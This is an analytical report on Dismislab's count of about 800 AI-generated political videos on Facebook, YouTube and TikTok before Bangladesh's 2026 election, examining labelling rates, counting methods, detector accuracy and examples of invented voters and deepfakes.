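# Dismislab's count of AI-generated campaign videos before Bangladesh's 2026 election

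## The election, the parties and the arrival of realistic AI video

Dismislab, a Bangladeshi fact-checking organisation, found more than 800 AI-generated videos on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok between 1 and 15 January 2026, ahead of the parliamentary election on 12 February. It published the count on 31 January. In *Unlabeled AI-generated media floods election campaigns as platforms fail to enforce rules*, Abrar and Islam found no AI label on 60% of the Facebook videos and on nearly all of those they checked on YouTube and TikTok. Most of the videos therefore had no AI label, but a sizeable minority did, so retellings are wrong when they describe all 800 as unlabelled, as they often do.

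An AI-generated video here means footage whose pictures, and usually voices, come from a generative model. Many of the videos in the count showed fictional shopkeepers, police officers and village women saying which party they would vote for. The election came eighteen months after an uprising removed the ruling party, and about eight months after the release of software that could generate such characters from a typed sentence.

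### From the 2024 uprising to the vote

Sheikh Hasina's Awami League had governed Bangladesh for 15 years and grown increasingly repressive when students began protesting public-sector job quotas in July 2024. The police responded violently, and UN human rights investigators later found reasonable grounds to believe that the state had carried out hundreds of extrajudicial killings. The protests became a mass uprising that drove Hasina from office in August. An interim government of technocrats, civil-society figures and student leaders took over under Muhammad Yunus, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate. The EU Election Observation Mission's *Bangladesh 2026 Final Report* (2026), based on more than two months of work in the country, is the fullest outside account of what followed.

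In May 2025 the interim government banned all Awami League activities under anti-terrorism law, and the Election Commission suspended the party's registration, which kept it off the ballot. The EU observers thought public order could justify a temporary suspension but doubted its legal basis, since the election law provides for cancelling a party's registration but not for suspending it. The party never asked a court to review the matter. Its supporters called for a boycott instead, and by election day TikTok posts with Awami League hashtags had drawn about 183 million views.

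The main contenders were the Bangladesh Nationalist Party (BNP) and Bangladesh Jamaat-e-Islami (Jamaat), which had been allies for years until shortly before Hasina fell and became rivals afterwards. The BNP had been the main opposition to Hasina and had boycotted the elections of 2014 and 2024. Jamaat, the largest Islamist party, was unregistered from 2013 to 2025. Opponents could attack Jamaat for having opposed independence from Pakistan in 1971, and the BNP over accusations that its local activists extorted money from small traders.

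Tarique Rahman led the BNP, having returned from 17 years in exile and succeeded his mother, Khaleda Zia, as leader after her death. Jamaat's best-known partner was the National Citizen Party (NCP), which leaders of the 2024 uprising had founded. Chatham House's *Bangladesh election reveals a transformed political landscape* (2026), a comment the London think tank published two days before the vote, describes their 11-party alliance as based more on strategic compromise than on shared belief. Some NCP founders resigned over the alliance, which followed the killing of Sharif Osman Hadi, a youth activist whom a gunman shot in Dhaka in December 2025.

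Each party has a symbol that appears on the ballot paper. The BNP's is the sheaf of paddy, Jamaat's is the scales, and the Awami League's, absent from the 2026 ballot, is the boat. A character in a video who says she loves the scales has therefore named her party, even if she doesn't say "Jamaat". Parties take these symbols seriously. When the BNP complained about the position of its sheaf on the general postal ballot, the Election Commission changed its plans and sent postal voters inside Bangladesh a different ballot paper.

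Official campaigning ran from 22 January until a 48-hour silence began on 10 February. All the main contenders campaigned before then, although the law forbade it. The fifteen days Dismislab covered ended a week before the official campaign opened, so its count reflects an early stage of the contest and leaves out the last three weeks, when the EU observers heard the rhetoric shift from policy to personal insults.

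Turnout on 12 February was 59.44% of about 127.7 million registered voters. The BNP won 208 of the 300 directly elected seats with 50.22% of the valid votes, Jamaat won 68 with 31.55%, and the NCP won six with 3.02%. Each constituency elects the one candidate with the most votes, which is how the BNP won more than two-thirds of the seats with half the vote. The BNP's alliance had 211 seats in total and Jamaat's had 77. Tarique Rahman became prime minister on 17 February. The EU observers called the election credible and the first genuinely competitive one since 2008. All the contesting parties accepted the overall outcome, though Jamaat and the NCP alleged irregularities in the counting.

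### Dismislab and its owner

Dismislab started in 2022 as a research initiative of Digitally Right Limited, according to its research lead (Aman, in *Our journey*). Its name combines the "dis" of disinformation and the "mis" of misinformation. According to Dismislab's *Transparency* page, Digitally Right, a private limited company whose founding directors are the journalists Badruddoza Babu and Miraj Ahmed Chowdhury, still owns Dismislab and funds it with earnings from research and other business. An independent firm audits the accounts each year. According to the same page, the owners manage finances and operations but take no part in deciding what to check or publish.

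That assurance comes from the organisation itself and does not identify Digitally Right's paying clients. The work offers a partial check, since the January report covers videos for and against both main parties, and the EU observers cited it in their account of local efforts against disinformation. However, *GNI Welcomes New Member*, a notice from the Global Network Initiative, a forum that Digitally Right joined as a civil-society member, describes the company as promoting digital rights in Bangladesh. A group with that agenda has a reason to look hard for platforms' failings. This is probably more relevant to how the January report frames its findings than to its count, which anyone with the list of pages could repeat while the posts stay up.

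### Who could see the videos

The EU observers named Facebook, YouTube and TikTok as the most important social platforms for news in Bangladesh. Global Voices' *The social media battlefield* (2026) gives 82.8 million internet users, or 47% of the population, and 64 million social media users. But the EU observers report more than 73 million users for Facebook alone. The two social media figures cannot both be counts of people at the same moment. Platform figures tend to count accounts, and one person may hold several.

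A household survey is a better guide to who is online. The Bangladesh Bureau of Statistics surveyed about 264,000 households for the fiscal year 2024–25. Hasan's *Rural areas lag behind as digital divide persists* reports that 53.4% of people used the internet, with 75.7% in towns and cities and 43.6% in the countryside. (The EU observers give a lower rural figure, 36.5%.) Half of men and about four in ten women owned a smartphone. Sharing was common, since 88.4% of people used a mobile phone but only 64.4% owned one. A video on a shared phone can reach people whom account totals leave out.

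In January 2025 the same bureau asked members of 45,000 households about their media habits and found that 59% read news on their mobile phones (Prothom Alo, *59pc people read news on their mobile phones*). According to MEA Tech Watch's *Survey Reveals Shift Away from Traditional Media in Bangladesh* (2025), 73% did not read newspapers for news, and the social platforms people trusted most were Facebook (31%) and YouTube (16.5%). Television remained the main source for large parts of the population. Younger people relied more on social media. Dhaka Tribune's *Survey* (2025) reports that 74% of the young people whom the Bangladesh Youth Leadership Center interviewed in person followed current affairs there, mainly on Facebook. There were 55.6 million young voters, more than two-fifths of the electorate.

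Digital skills were weakest in the villages. The EU observers cite 2020 research that found 82% of rural people had few digital skills or none. Villagers had the least practice at spotting fake videos, but they were also the least likely to be online to see them, so their weak skills alone don't show that the invented villagers in the videos were fooling real ones.

### What Veo 3 changed

AI played only a small part in the previous election, in January 2024. In *GenAI Storms Bangladesh’s Pre-Election Campaigns*, an earlier Dismislab investigation, Toma (2025) recalls a handful of cases, typically a fake video of a candidate withdrawing from the race. Most disinformation that year relied on doctored pictures, misleading videos and plain text. Politicians elsewhere in South Asia went further. In Pakistan, speeches in a clone of former prime minister Imran Khan's voice circulated during the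 election while he was in prison. Indian parties and candidates spent an estimated $50 million on AI-generated content before their own 2024 vote.

In May 2025, Google released Veo 3, a model that turns written descriptions into video. Viewers could often recognise videos from earlier tools by their warped faces, awkward speech and distorted movement. Veo 3 removed most of those signs, although Toma still heard a slightly mechanical rhythm in the voices.

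To make a campaign video with it, the user types a description of a person, a place and what the person should say. The model returns a clip of about eight seconds in which that person speaks. The face, voice and setting are all synthetic, so nobody has to hire an actor, find a location or persuade a real voter to say the line. To get a longer video, the user generates more clips from new prompts and joins them in an ordinary editing program. Some makers then add a watermark or their page's logo.

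Eight seconds is long enough for a street interview, though not for much of an argument. Many of the early Bangladeshi videos were interviews in which an unseen reporter asks a passer-by who will get her vote, and she answers. In one, a woman on her way home from the market, whose vermilion-lined parting marks her as a married Hindu, says she is voting for Jamaat. Several such answers joined together look like a survey of public opinion, and because each clip has a new speaker, no face has to stay the same from one clip to the next.

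The joins between clips are another clue that a video is AI-generated. Abrar and Islam noticed that the scene changed at least every eight seconds in two of the January videos, one for each main party. This clue is useful but weak on its own, because an editor can cut real footage to the same rhythm and a different model may produce clips of a different length.

By mid-June 2025, about a month after Veo 3's release, Jamaat supporters were posting dozens of these videos, and BNP supporters followed within days. The timing suggests that they used Veo 3, and the people behind the Facebook page Jamaat Shibir Supporters (Shibir is Jamaat's student wing) told Toma that they had. For most of the other clips, she inferred the tool from their length, their joins, and the look and sound of the speakers.

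### Invented people, deepfakes and older tricks

The researchers who studied this campaign met several kinds of misleading media, and the differences affect what a fact-checker can prove.

An invented person is a realistic figure in an AI-generated video who does not depict a real person. One such figure, an old man in a busy market, appeared on Facebook on 4 January. He said he would vote for the sheaf of paddy because the BNP would give people like him family and health cards, and he would no longer have to work every day as a labourer. A fact-checker can show that he is synthetic but cannot ask a real person to confirm or deny the statement.

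A deepfake is AI-made or AI-altered media that shows a real, identifiable person saying or doing something they did not say or do. One January video used the likeness of Zaima Rahman, Tarique Rahman's daughter, to announce that her family had legally adopted Fatema Begum, her late grandmother's longtime companion. Fact-checkers established that the family had not adopted her.

A cheapfake is made without AI, by trimming a recording, writing a false caption or passing off old footage as new. Chatham House describes a surge of short clips of party leaders' remarks on religion, taken out of context to provoke outrage. An even simpler format is the photocard, a single graphic with a headline, a portrait and a news outlet's logo. Bangladeshi newsrooms use photocards on Facebook, and forgers copy them. Fake breaking-news cards from pages posing as news outlets drew more engagement than anything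 else the EU observers found during the campaign, including AI-generated video.

An AI label is a notice from the platform or the uploader that AI made or altered a post. Facebook's label reads "AI info".

Another term, softfake, comes close to describing the market man. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the AI evaluation group Humane Intelligence, used it in *Nature* in 2024 for media doctored, often by a candidate's own campaign team, to make the candidate more appealing. Videos of invented voters can serve the same purpose, but they contain no doctored candidate, and a good many attack a rival. Jamaat attributed those on its side to supporters and local media cells and denied any organised campaign. Some of the Zaima Rahman videos, in which her likeness asks for votes, are closer to Chowdhury's definition, and they are also deepfakes.

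Toma sent Chowdhury a sample of the June videos. Chowdhury placed them in a middle ground, like deepfakes but without the malice, and thought them more dangerous than ordinary deepfakes because people are "often less on guard". Her worry is plausible, since few viewers would think to check a video of a stranger with shopping bags. But it was an expert's reaction to a handful of clips, and she had not tested it on viewers.

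## How Dismislab counted the videos and their labels

Through daily monitoring, Dismislab's staff found 21 Facebook pages and profiles that regularly posted AI-generated videos. They collected every video these had posted from 1 to 15 January, kept the ones made with AI, and sorted those into election campaigning, general political promotion and other videos. Abrar and Islam then found that seven of the 21 also posted on YouTube and two on TikTok, and added the AI-generated videos uploaded there in the same fifteen days. Finally, they checked which of the videos had an AI label.

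Collecting everything a page posts in a fixed period is a sound way to measure labelling because it keeps researchers from picking up mainly viral or unlabelled clips. The June 2025 investigation lacked this safeguard because Toma used the videos that appeared in her own Facebook feed, and Facebook chooses what each user sees.

### 807 uploads, about 567 without a label

Abrar and Islam give the number of videos and the unlabelled percentage for each platform. They don't give a total for unlabelled videos, but readers can calculate it from these figures.

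| Platform | Pages, channels or accounts | AI-generated videos | Share without a label | Number without a label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 21 | 576 | 60% | about 346 |
| YouTube | 7 | 181 | 94.48% | 171 |
| TikTok | 2 | 50 | 100% | 50 |
| All three | | 807 | about 70% | about 567 |

The "over 800" in the report is therefore 576 + 181 + 50 = 807. The YouTube figure is exact, since 171 is the only whole number of videos out of 181 that gives 94.48%. The Facebook figure is slightly uncertain because 60% of 576 is 345.6. If Abrar and Islam rounded to the nearest whole per cent, there could be anywhere from 343 to 348 unlabelled Facebook videos. That puts the total number of unlabelled videos between 564 and 569, or about 70% of 807.

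About 240 of the roughly 800 uploads had a label, some 230 on Facebook and ten on YouTube, so the phrase "800 unlabelled videos" overstates the number by more than 40%. Prothom Alo's *Unlabelled AI videos fuel confusion ahead of polls*, which appeared the day after Dismislab's report, says that most of the AI videos on the three platforms are not identified as AI-generated, and then that Dismislab found around 800 "such AI-generated videos". A reader can take "such" to mean unlabelled. The article gives the correct rate for each platform in its fourth paragraph, but fewer people read that far than read the headline and opening. Dismislab's own headline also begins with "Unlabeled".

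The error matters most for Facebook, where two in five of the AI-generated videos had a label, compared with one in eighteen on the YouTube channels. The inflated figure hides that difference. The combined unlabelled rate of 70% hides some of it too, so the separate rates are more useful. Facebook supplied 71% of the uploads, so its rate dominates the average, which would have been higher if Dismislab had followed more TikTok accounts like the two it found.

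Some of the 807 uploads are copies, because a clip that a page posted on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok was counted three times. The number of distinct videos could range from 576, if every YouTube and TikTok upload repeated a Facebook video, to 807, if none did. The true number is probably nearer 576, because Abrar and Islam write that the seven pages posted "the same videos" on YouTube. The averages fit that description, at about 27 videos per Facebook page, 26 per YouTube channel and 25 per TikTok account.

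The figure of 576 is a minimum only if no video appeared twice on Facebook. In June 2025, Toma saw party supporters downloading each other's clips and reposting them, sometimes on a rival party's pages, and she removed the repeats before counting. Abrar and Islam don't mention removing repeats, so the number of distinct videos could be below 576 if the same reposting went on in January.

For labelling, though, uploads are the right thing to count because labels apply to each copy separately. The same clip can have a label on one platform and none on another. Counting distinct videos would better measure how much material the makers produced.

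### What a sample of 21 pages leaves out

Dismislab looked for pages that regularly posted AI videos, so its count doesn't show what share of campaign content was AI-generated. It did not sample ordinary party pages, where most videos may have been real footage of rallies and speeches. Abrar and Islam can't be faulted for this, since they never claim to measure that share. But the verb "floods" in their headline suggests a proportion, which the study doesn't measure.

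Dismislab collected all the videos from the 21 pages and set aside the ones made without AI, but published only the number that remained, 576. It could also have reported what share of the pages' videos were AI-generated. Without that share, readers can't tell whether the 576 were nearly everything the pages posted or a small part of it.

The count of 807 leaves out people who posted an AI video once or twice, pages the monitors never came across, and YouTube and TikTok accounts with no connection to one of the 21 pages. If the researchers identified the AI-made videos correctly, the true number of uploads across the three platforms was higher than 807, but nothing in the study indicates how much higher.

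Some of the videos may also have had little to do with the election. The researchers sorted them into three groups, including "other", but did not publish a count for any group. The 576 appear to be all the AI-generated videos the pages posted, so "800 AI-generated videos from political pages" is a safer description than "800 campaign videos".

The labelling rates depend on even fewer people than the number of pages suggests. One administrator told Dismislab that he or she ran three of the pages in the study, so at most 19 separate operators ran the 21 pages. A single operator who never declares the use of AI can add dozens of unlabelled videos. None of the 50 TikTok videos had a label, but they came from only two accounts, so this may reflect little more than the habits of two uploaders. If they had come from 50 unrelated users, the absence of labels would be good evidence that fewer than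 about 6% of such videos had one. In June, Toma had found an AI notice of some kind on 17 of the 26 TikTok videos she sampled.

Dismislab found that most of these videos had no label. AFP's fact-checkers also documented hundreds of AI-generated videos on Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and Instagram, and few had an AI disclaimer, according to an AFP story in Digital Journal. Repeating Dismislab's check on Facebook requires the main app, because the label did not appear on a computer or in Facebook Lite, the version for cheaper phones.

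Abrar and Islam also give no total for views, which vary widely between such clips. *They look like voters. They're AI* (Rabbi, 2026), a Daily Star article on an earlier Dismislab investigation, describes a 28-second clip of a fruit seller criticising the BNP that had more than 8 million views. An AI-generated clip of a police officer that Dismislab checked in December had 783 views in the Facebook group where its staff found it. A count of uploads gives both clips the same weight. If the most popular videos were unlabelled, the unlabelled share of views was well above 70%, and if they were labelled, it was lower.

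### How fact-checkers recognise an AI-generated video

The count depends on telling AI-generated videos from real ones. Abrar and Islam don't explain how they did this for each video, beyond noting the eight-second cuts in two of them. Other Dismislab investigations from the same winter show more of how its staff work.

In a 16-second video from December 2025, for example, a police officer stands at what looks like a press conference and announces a survey that gives Jamaat 190 seats and the BNP 40. In *Viral police officer's statement about election survey is AI-generated*, Tabassum first examined the lettering. The officer's nameplate had Bangla letters that formed no word. The logo on the wall behind him read "BANNNICH POLICE" until the eight-second mark, when both words changed into different nonsense and a second nameplate appeared in front of him. Tabassum then searched for news of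 the survey and found none. Finally, she ran the video through Hive Moderation, a commercial detection tool, which gave a 98% likelihood that it was AI-generated.

The change at eight seconds is expected where two Veo 3 clips join. A prompt rarely specifies the writing on a wall, so the model generates the lettering again for the second clip, and the two versions don't match. A cut in real footage wouldn't change the writing, so a mismatch at the join is much better evidence of AI generation than the join alone.

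In a separate investigation that January, Dismislab examined 35 videos from one Facebook page, Uttorbongo Television. Rabbi lists the signs of AI generation that Dismislab's staff found: skin that looked too smooth, wrinkles that changed shape while a person spoke, eyes that never blinked, distorted fingers, and mouths that did not match the words. The staff also used two automatic checks.

One was for SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google's tools embed in the pictures and sound they generate. Google's detector reported that AI had created or edited both the audio and the video. A positive result is about the strongest evidence available. According to *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026), Google's own evaluation of one version of the detector, made for a partner, used a setting that allows a false alarm on one unmarked file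 in a thousand. That rate may not hold for every file a fact-checker uploads. A negative result is much weaker evidence, since a video from another company's model would normally have no Google watermark.

Dismislab's other check was DeepFake-O-Meter, a free website from the University at Buffalo. A user uploads a file and chooses among several detection algorithms, each of which returns a percentage likelihood that AI made the content, according to the university's article *DeepFake O'Meter*. The algorithms look for different traces and can disagree. The site's *DeepFake-o-meter* notice warns that they are research prototypes and may give inaccurate or inconsistent results.

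Running many detectors raises the chance of a false alarm. If each of ten detectors wrongly flagged 5% of real videos, and their mistakes were unrelated, at least one would flag a real video about 40% of the time. A fact-checker who reported only the highest score could therefore make many real videos look suspicious. Each score is also the output of the detector's own model, so a score of 98% does not mean that 98 out of 100 such videos are AI-made. Finding out how often a score that high is right requires testing the detector on videos of known origin.

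Agreement between fact-checking groups doesn't fully rule out detector errors, because the groups tend to use the same tools. BanglaFact, another Bangladeshi fact-checker, also used DeepFake-O-Meter and Hive Moderation when it studied AI-generated content, so a flaw in either detector would affect both its results and Dismislab's.

### How often detectors and viewers are wrong

A detector can mistake an AI-generated video for a real one or flag a real video as AI-generated. Reducing one kind of mistake usually increases the other, so a single accuracy figure means little unless readers also know how often each kind occurs.

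Hive Moderation did much better in tests on still images than on video. *Abductive Corroboration* cites tests in which it correctly classified 98% of 630 artworks and all of another 200 still images. In *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tried it on 173 political videos that had circulated on social media, mostly in the United States, and it classified only 44.5% of them correctly. They write that the tool tended to flag real videos as fake, but their results show the opposite. It got 96 videos wrong, and only 27 of the 173 were real, so most of its mistakes must have been fakes that it labelled as real. It missed about two-thirds of the fakes.

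Hive tended to miss fakes in that test, so a high score from it deserves more trust than a low one. This gives Tabassum's fact-check some support. The two other commercial tools that Lin and colleagues tried on video, Incode and AI or Not, were right about 77% and 75% of the time. All three did worse than a rule that calls every video fake, which does well because most of the collection was fake. The collection also included older face-swaps and simple edits, which pose a different detection problem from people generated entirely by Veo 3.

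Detectors did badly in later tests that used newer video models. In *Reality Perception Gap*, Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026) assembled 10,000 videos, about 70% of them AI-made, and simulated reposting, in which each platform compresses the video again and some detail is lost. They tested 18 detectors, each set to flag only 1% of real videos, and none caught more than 15% of the fakes.

Compression explains part of the failure. Some detectors look for faint, fine-grained patterns that a video model leaves in the picture, and compression removes that kind of detail. Liu and colleagues measured how often a detector gives a random fake a higher score than a random real video. Guessing would achieve 50%. The rate for a detector called WaveRep fell from 93% on fresh files to nearly 50% after five rounds of compression. Clips that Bangladeshi party supporters download and repost go through this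 kind of compression.

Detectors can also mistake real phone footage for AI-generated video. A detector called D3, which looks at how the picture changes from frame to frame, held up well under compression but already flagged nearly half of the real videos in the collection. Its false alarm rate was 39 percentage points higher on real videos with ordinary camera flaws, such as repeated refocusing or grain in poor light, than on other real videos. A genuine interview filmed on a cheap phone in a dim market could easily have those flaws.

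Neither of these tests included Veo. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the Bangladeshi videos because it tested clips of one person speaking, including some from Veo 3.1, a later version of Veo 3. Most of the nine detectors, all trained on an older collection of face-swaps, ranked the videos little better than chance. When the researchers retrained the best detector on videos from a different modern generator, its ranking score on Veo 3.1 rose from 77% to 96%. Detectors can apparently be trained to recognise these videos, but a fact-checker who uses a free tool may have no way of knowing what it was trained on.

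People without tools also do poorly. Shykula and colleagues showed clips to student volunteers, who recognised 52.6% of the AI-generated ones overall and 47.5% of those from Veo 3.1, and called 24% of the real clips fake. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), reviewers of crisis footage recognised 52.9% of videos from commercial-type, closed models and mistook 22.8% of real ones for AI. Liu and colleagues gave 22 clips to 212 undergraduates and 13 AI specialists. The specialists were right 52% of the time and the students 55%, though 13 specialists are too few to show whether expertise helps.

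These figures don't apply directly to Dismislab's staff, who had much more evidence. Shykula and colleagues muted their clips and cut them to five seconds, which removed the voice and any join at eight seconds, and they rejected source footage containing lettering. Voices, joins and lettering were among the clues Dismislab relied on most. Its researchers could also look at a page's other videos, search for the event in the news and take as long as they liked.

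Choosing pages known for AI video also made Dismislab's AI labels more likely to be right. Suppose 80 of a page's 100 videos are AI-made. Someone with the volunteers' accuracy would flag about 42 of those and 5 of the real ones, so nine in ten flags would be right. On a page where only 20 of the 100 are AI-made, the same person would flag about 11 AI-made videos and 19 real ones, so most of the flags would be wrong. The same selection rules out any estimate of AI's share of the campaign. Dismislab had better evidence for three of the pages, because their administrator told it about making AI-generated campaign videos.

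None of this gives an error rate for the 807 videos. To get one, Dismislab would have to publish its judgement of each video and have a second group judge the same videos without seeing those judgements. But the effect of mistakes on the labelling result can be estimated. Nearly all mistakes would involve unlabelled videos, because an AI label is itself good evidence that a video is AI-made. If a tenth of the 567 unlabelled videos were really camera footage, the unlabelled share would drop from 70% to 68%. If the researchers had instead missed the same number of convincing, unlabelled AI videos, the share would rise to 72%. The numbers of labelled and unlabelled videos would be equal only if 327 of the 567 were real footage.

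## What the videos showed and who posted them

Abrar and Islam describe about twenty of the 807 videos. They published no count by type, so their examples show what kinds of video the pages posted but not how common each kind was. Supporters of both main parties used invented people to praise their own side and attack the other. In the published examples, police officers and Hindus often speak for Jamaat, while children and Islamic preachers speak for the BNP.

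### Invented voters, officers and children

In the simplest videos, an ordinary person says how he or she will vote and gives a reason. The old man in the market, for example, expected family and health cards from the BNP. In a video posted the next day, 5 January, a woman in a village says that the scales are the symbol of justice and that she loves Jamaat because justice means fair treatment for everyone. Both speakers look like neighbours rather than party workers.

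Jamaat's supporters invented voters from many walks of life. Bubun and Ayon (2026) examined 97 AI-generated items on Facebook, most of them videos, for the Daily Star article *Onslaught of AI content aims to sway voters*. They describe characters including rickshaw pullers and other working people who back Jamaat, and a man in a desert who says that as a migrant he has "seen everything" and will vote for the party. Other characters praise Jamaat for giving up seats to its allies. One says the party will contest the election alongside the freedom fighters of 1971 and the "July warriors" of 2024, which answers the old charge that Jamaat opposed independence.

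One video imitates a survey. A supposed journalist asks seven people how they will vote, and whoever wrote the prompts chose their answers. Five strongly favour Jamaat and two support the BNP. Including the two BNP supporters makes the video look more like honest reporting. Jamaat's 71% support in the video is more than twice the share of the vote it went on to win.

Hindu characters were useful to Jamaat's supporters because few people would expect Hindus to back an Islamist party. About a tenth of the population is non-Muslim, mostly Hindu, according to *Coordinated Indian AI disinformation, including ‘Hindu genocide’ claims, threatens Bangladesh elections* (2026), an AFP story in Malay Mail. In one video, a woman introduces herself as a Hindu and says that Jamaat will be her community's first choice. She says it would keep them safer than the other party, whose leaders she calls thugs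 and extortionists. Hindu characters help either side because they seem to know firsthand how safe Hindus feel, and Jamaat's opponents used them too. In a video that AFP's fact-checkers debunked, a computer-generated Hindu woman alleges that Hindus face exile to India unless they vote for Jamaat.

Videos with police and army characters use the authority of institutions that should stay out of party politics. In one, a policewoman in khaki says Jamaat is immensely popular and foreign superpowers want it in power. Another officer says he personally believes the country would be better off under Jamaat. On one page, Akhi's Story, Bubun and Ayon found six AI-generated videos of police officers condemning the BNP's alleged crimes or celebrating a coming Jamaat victory. They also describe an army officer who says only Jamaat can free the country of terror and extortion.

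On 14 January, the army warned on its official Facebook page that people were using AI-generated content and misleading photocards to damage its image. Four days later, a video of a man in army uniform asking for votes for a party was still online and had passed a million views, according to Prothom Alo's *AI-generated videos spread disinformation online, authorities yet to act*.

Several pro-BNP videos show small children, some in clothes made with sheaves of paddy. One girl quotes Tarique Rahman as saying that the country belongs to the common people. Another says that hearing his name gives her hope that the country will become even better. Children can't vote, so these videos can't be mistaken for evidence of how people will vote, and their appeal is purely emotional.

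BNP supporters also invented religious figures. In a 16-second reel from a page called Next Insight Network, a man dressed as an Islamic preacher accuses Jamaat of abandoning the Islam practised in Madinah, the city where Muhammad founded the first Muslim community. In another video, a character points out that the BNP nominated four people from Jamiat Ulama-e-Islam Bangladesh, an Islamic party, and calls the BNP the true pro-Islamic party. These videos challenge Jamaat on religion, where its supporters claim an advantage.

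### Extortion and 1971

Most attacks on the BNP in these videos concern extortion. In one, a shopkeeper says that people connected to the BNP eat at his shop without paying and threaten to close it when he asks for money. He promises to vote for Jamaat instead. Other videos attack the family card benefit. An AI-generated Hindu woman tells viewers to meet BNP workers with brooms if they come offering the card.

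Most attacks on Jamaat concern its loyalty to Bangladesh. In a video made to look like a podcast, a character says Jamaat is loyal to Pakistan. Another video claims that Jamaat, having failed to turn Bangladesh into Pakistan in 1971, now wants to turn it into Afghanistan. One woman says a single Jamaat supporter walking behind her would scare her more than a pack of dogs.

Extortion and the 1971 war were already the standard charges against the two parties. The videos added invented witnesses who, unlike real shopkeepers, can complain on camera without risking retaliation.

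Some videos probably weren't meant to fool anyone. Prothom Alo describes videos of women in bikinis who say they will vote for an Islamist party, and of a monkey that asks for votes. Viewers don't need an AI label to recognize the monkey video as a joke. The count of 807 may include satire of this kind, although Abrar and Islam don't mention any.

### Opinions and checkable claims

The woman who says she loves the scales is expressing an opinion, so a fact-checker can show that she doesn't exist but not that she is wrong to prefer Jamaat. The police officer who announced a survey giving Jamaat 190 seats made a factual claim, which someone can check without knowing anything about AI. Raso, writing for Dismislab, reports that fact-checkers found no evidence that the police had conducted or released such a survey.

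Other videos contain similar claims about named people. The makers of one falsely claimed that Tasnim Jara had left the NCP to join the BNP. She had left the NCP, but she was standing as an independent in Dhaka-9. In others, makers accused the BNP leader Mirza Abbas of involvement in the murder of Sharif Osman Hadi, which Abrar and Islam call false. A character in a June 2025 video said the BNP had murdered more than 150 people. Toma found no credible evidence for this, though that does not prove it untrue.

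The shopkeeper video is harder to classify. The shopkeeper is AI-generated, so the specific events he describes never happened to him. But he names no street, date or culprit, so there is nothing to investigate, and the fact that he is fake doesn't show that BNP activists never took free meals from anyone. A viewer who already believes they do can accept that the man isn't real and still think the video is fair.

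Videos that make false claims need a different correction from videos that express opinions. A fact-checker can answer a false claim with facts, and the answer still holds if someone repeats the claim in a photocard or a speech. For an opinion video, the only correction is that AI generated the speaker, so an AI label matters more there. A label on the police survey video would show viewers that the officer is synthetic, but they would still have to work out that the survey is fabricated too.

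The distinction may also affect which videos broke the rules. The Election Commission's code bans using AI with "dishonest intent", and the commission's spokesman, Md. Ruhul Amin Mollick, told Dismislab that this mainly means spreading false information. He said criticism is acceptable if it involves no false or fabricated claims. His explanation leaves unclear whether a video of an invented woman giving an opinion would break the code.

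Even an opinion video misleads viewers by presenting a voter who does not exist. Dozens of these invented supporters, spread across religions and occupations, can make a party look more widely popular than it is, even if none of the videos contains a false statement about the party or its rivals.

Bubun and Ayon made a similar distinction but set the boundary differently. They classed 50 of their 97 items as "manipulation", meaning content that stirs up fear or bias, or presents false choices, without verifiable evidence. They classed about two-fifths as disinformation. Their example of manipulation is an unsupported claim that a party's members are agents of India. This is a factual claim, though vague, so the 50 items are not all opinions.

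### Uttorbongo Television

Uttorbongo Television ("North Bengal Television"), the page that Dismislab investigated in January 2026, started on Facebook in October 2021 as Human Help. Its owners renamed it Help Mission the same day, Hum Bolo that December, and Uttorbongo Television in July 2022. It once carried charity appeals and motivational posts, according to Jago News' *Humans who never lived now shape public opinion in Bangladesh’s politics*, which summarises the investigation. Facebook listed seven administrators for the page, all in Bangladesh.

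The page began posting AI-generated political videos in mid-December 2025, within days of the announcement of the election schedule. Jago News reports that the first, on 15 December, showed a grandmotherly woman declaring her support for Jamaat. Rabbi gives the same starting date but also dates a clip of an elderly woman to 12 December, probably by mistake. Four more invented voters had appeared by the next morning. The 35 videos that Dismislab examined included a series showing Hindu voters supporting Jamaat, including elderly men in dhotis, women with conch-shell bangles and young people with local accents. A video of one of the Hindu men drew more than 1.6 million views.

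The page had just over 90,000 followers when Dismislab wrote about it, so the 8 million views of its fruit-seller clip came to nearly 90 per follower. Even if many people watched the clip more than once, most of the views must have come from outside the page's following, through shares or Facebook's recommendations. By 18 January, the page had grown to 106,000 followers.

A video that appeared on 10 January shows a middle-aged woman with one arm saying that BNP leaders took money from her for a disability allowance card, never delivered it, and threatened her when she asked for the money back. By the evening of 18 January, the video had nearly a million views, about 55,000 reactions and more than 21,000 shares. Prothom Alo found that the video was AI-generated, and AFP's fact-checkers also debunked it.

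The woman closely resembles Rikta, a garment worker who lost an arm in 2013 when Rana Plaza, a building of clothing factories near Dhaka, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. The Dissent, an investigative outlet, concluded that the maker appeared to have used Rikta's image, according to Rabbi. If so, the video is a deepfake of a real person, even though the speaker never gives a name, and it uses a well-known disaster victim's face to accuse a party of robbing her. Two newsrooms noticed the resemblance, but it doesn't prove that the maker used Rikta's image, since a prompt for a Bangladeshi woman with one arm might produce a similar face by chance.

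Uttorbongo posted AI-generated videos so often that it was probably one of the 21 pages in Dismislab's count, although Abrar and Islam do not name the pages. It was still attacking the BNP when The Daily Star's reporters looked at it. Dawn's *Bangladesh election* (2026), a reprint of another Daily Star investigation, describes one video in which an elephant handler in a staged interview calls the BNP the "real extortionist".

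When Bubun and Ayon contacted Uttorbongo and a similar page, Haque Television, both denied any political ties and said their videos aimed to present the "truth" to society. Neither would say directly whether the content was authentic or whether it misled the public. Both also said all their reactions, comments and shares came from real people. Bubun and Ayon write that their findings contradict this, but the only evidence they give is that many comments under one video seemed to come from bots.

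The denial of political ties could be true if it means only that no party owns or pays the page. Any broader denial is hard to believe, because the page's videos show a series of invented Hindu characters who all vote for the scales.

### Who made the videos, and why

The best evidence about motives comes from the administrator of three of the 21 pages, whom Abrar and Islam do not name. The administrator told Dismislab that they made AI-generated campaign videos because they wanted to see an Islamic party in power. They denied any direct financial motive but said the pages do generate income. Both statements may be true. But this is one person's account of their own motives, and it doesn't establish the motives behind the other 18 pages. Dismislab published no similar interview with anyone who made videos for the BNP.

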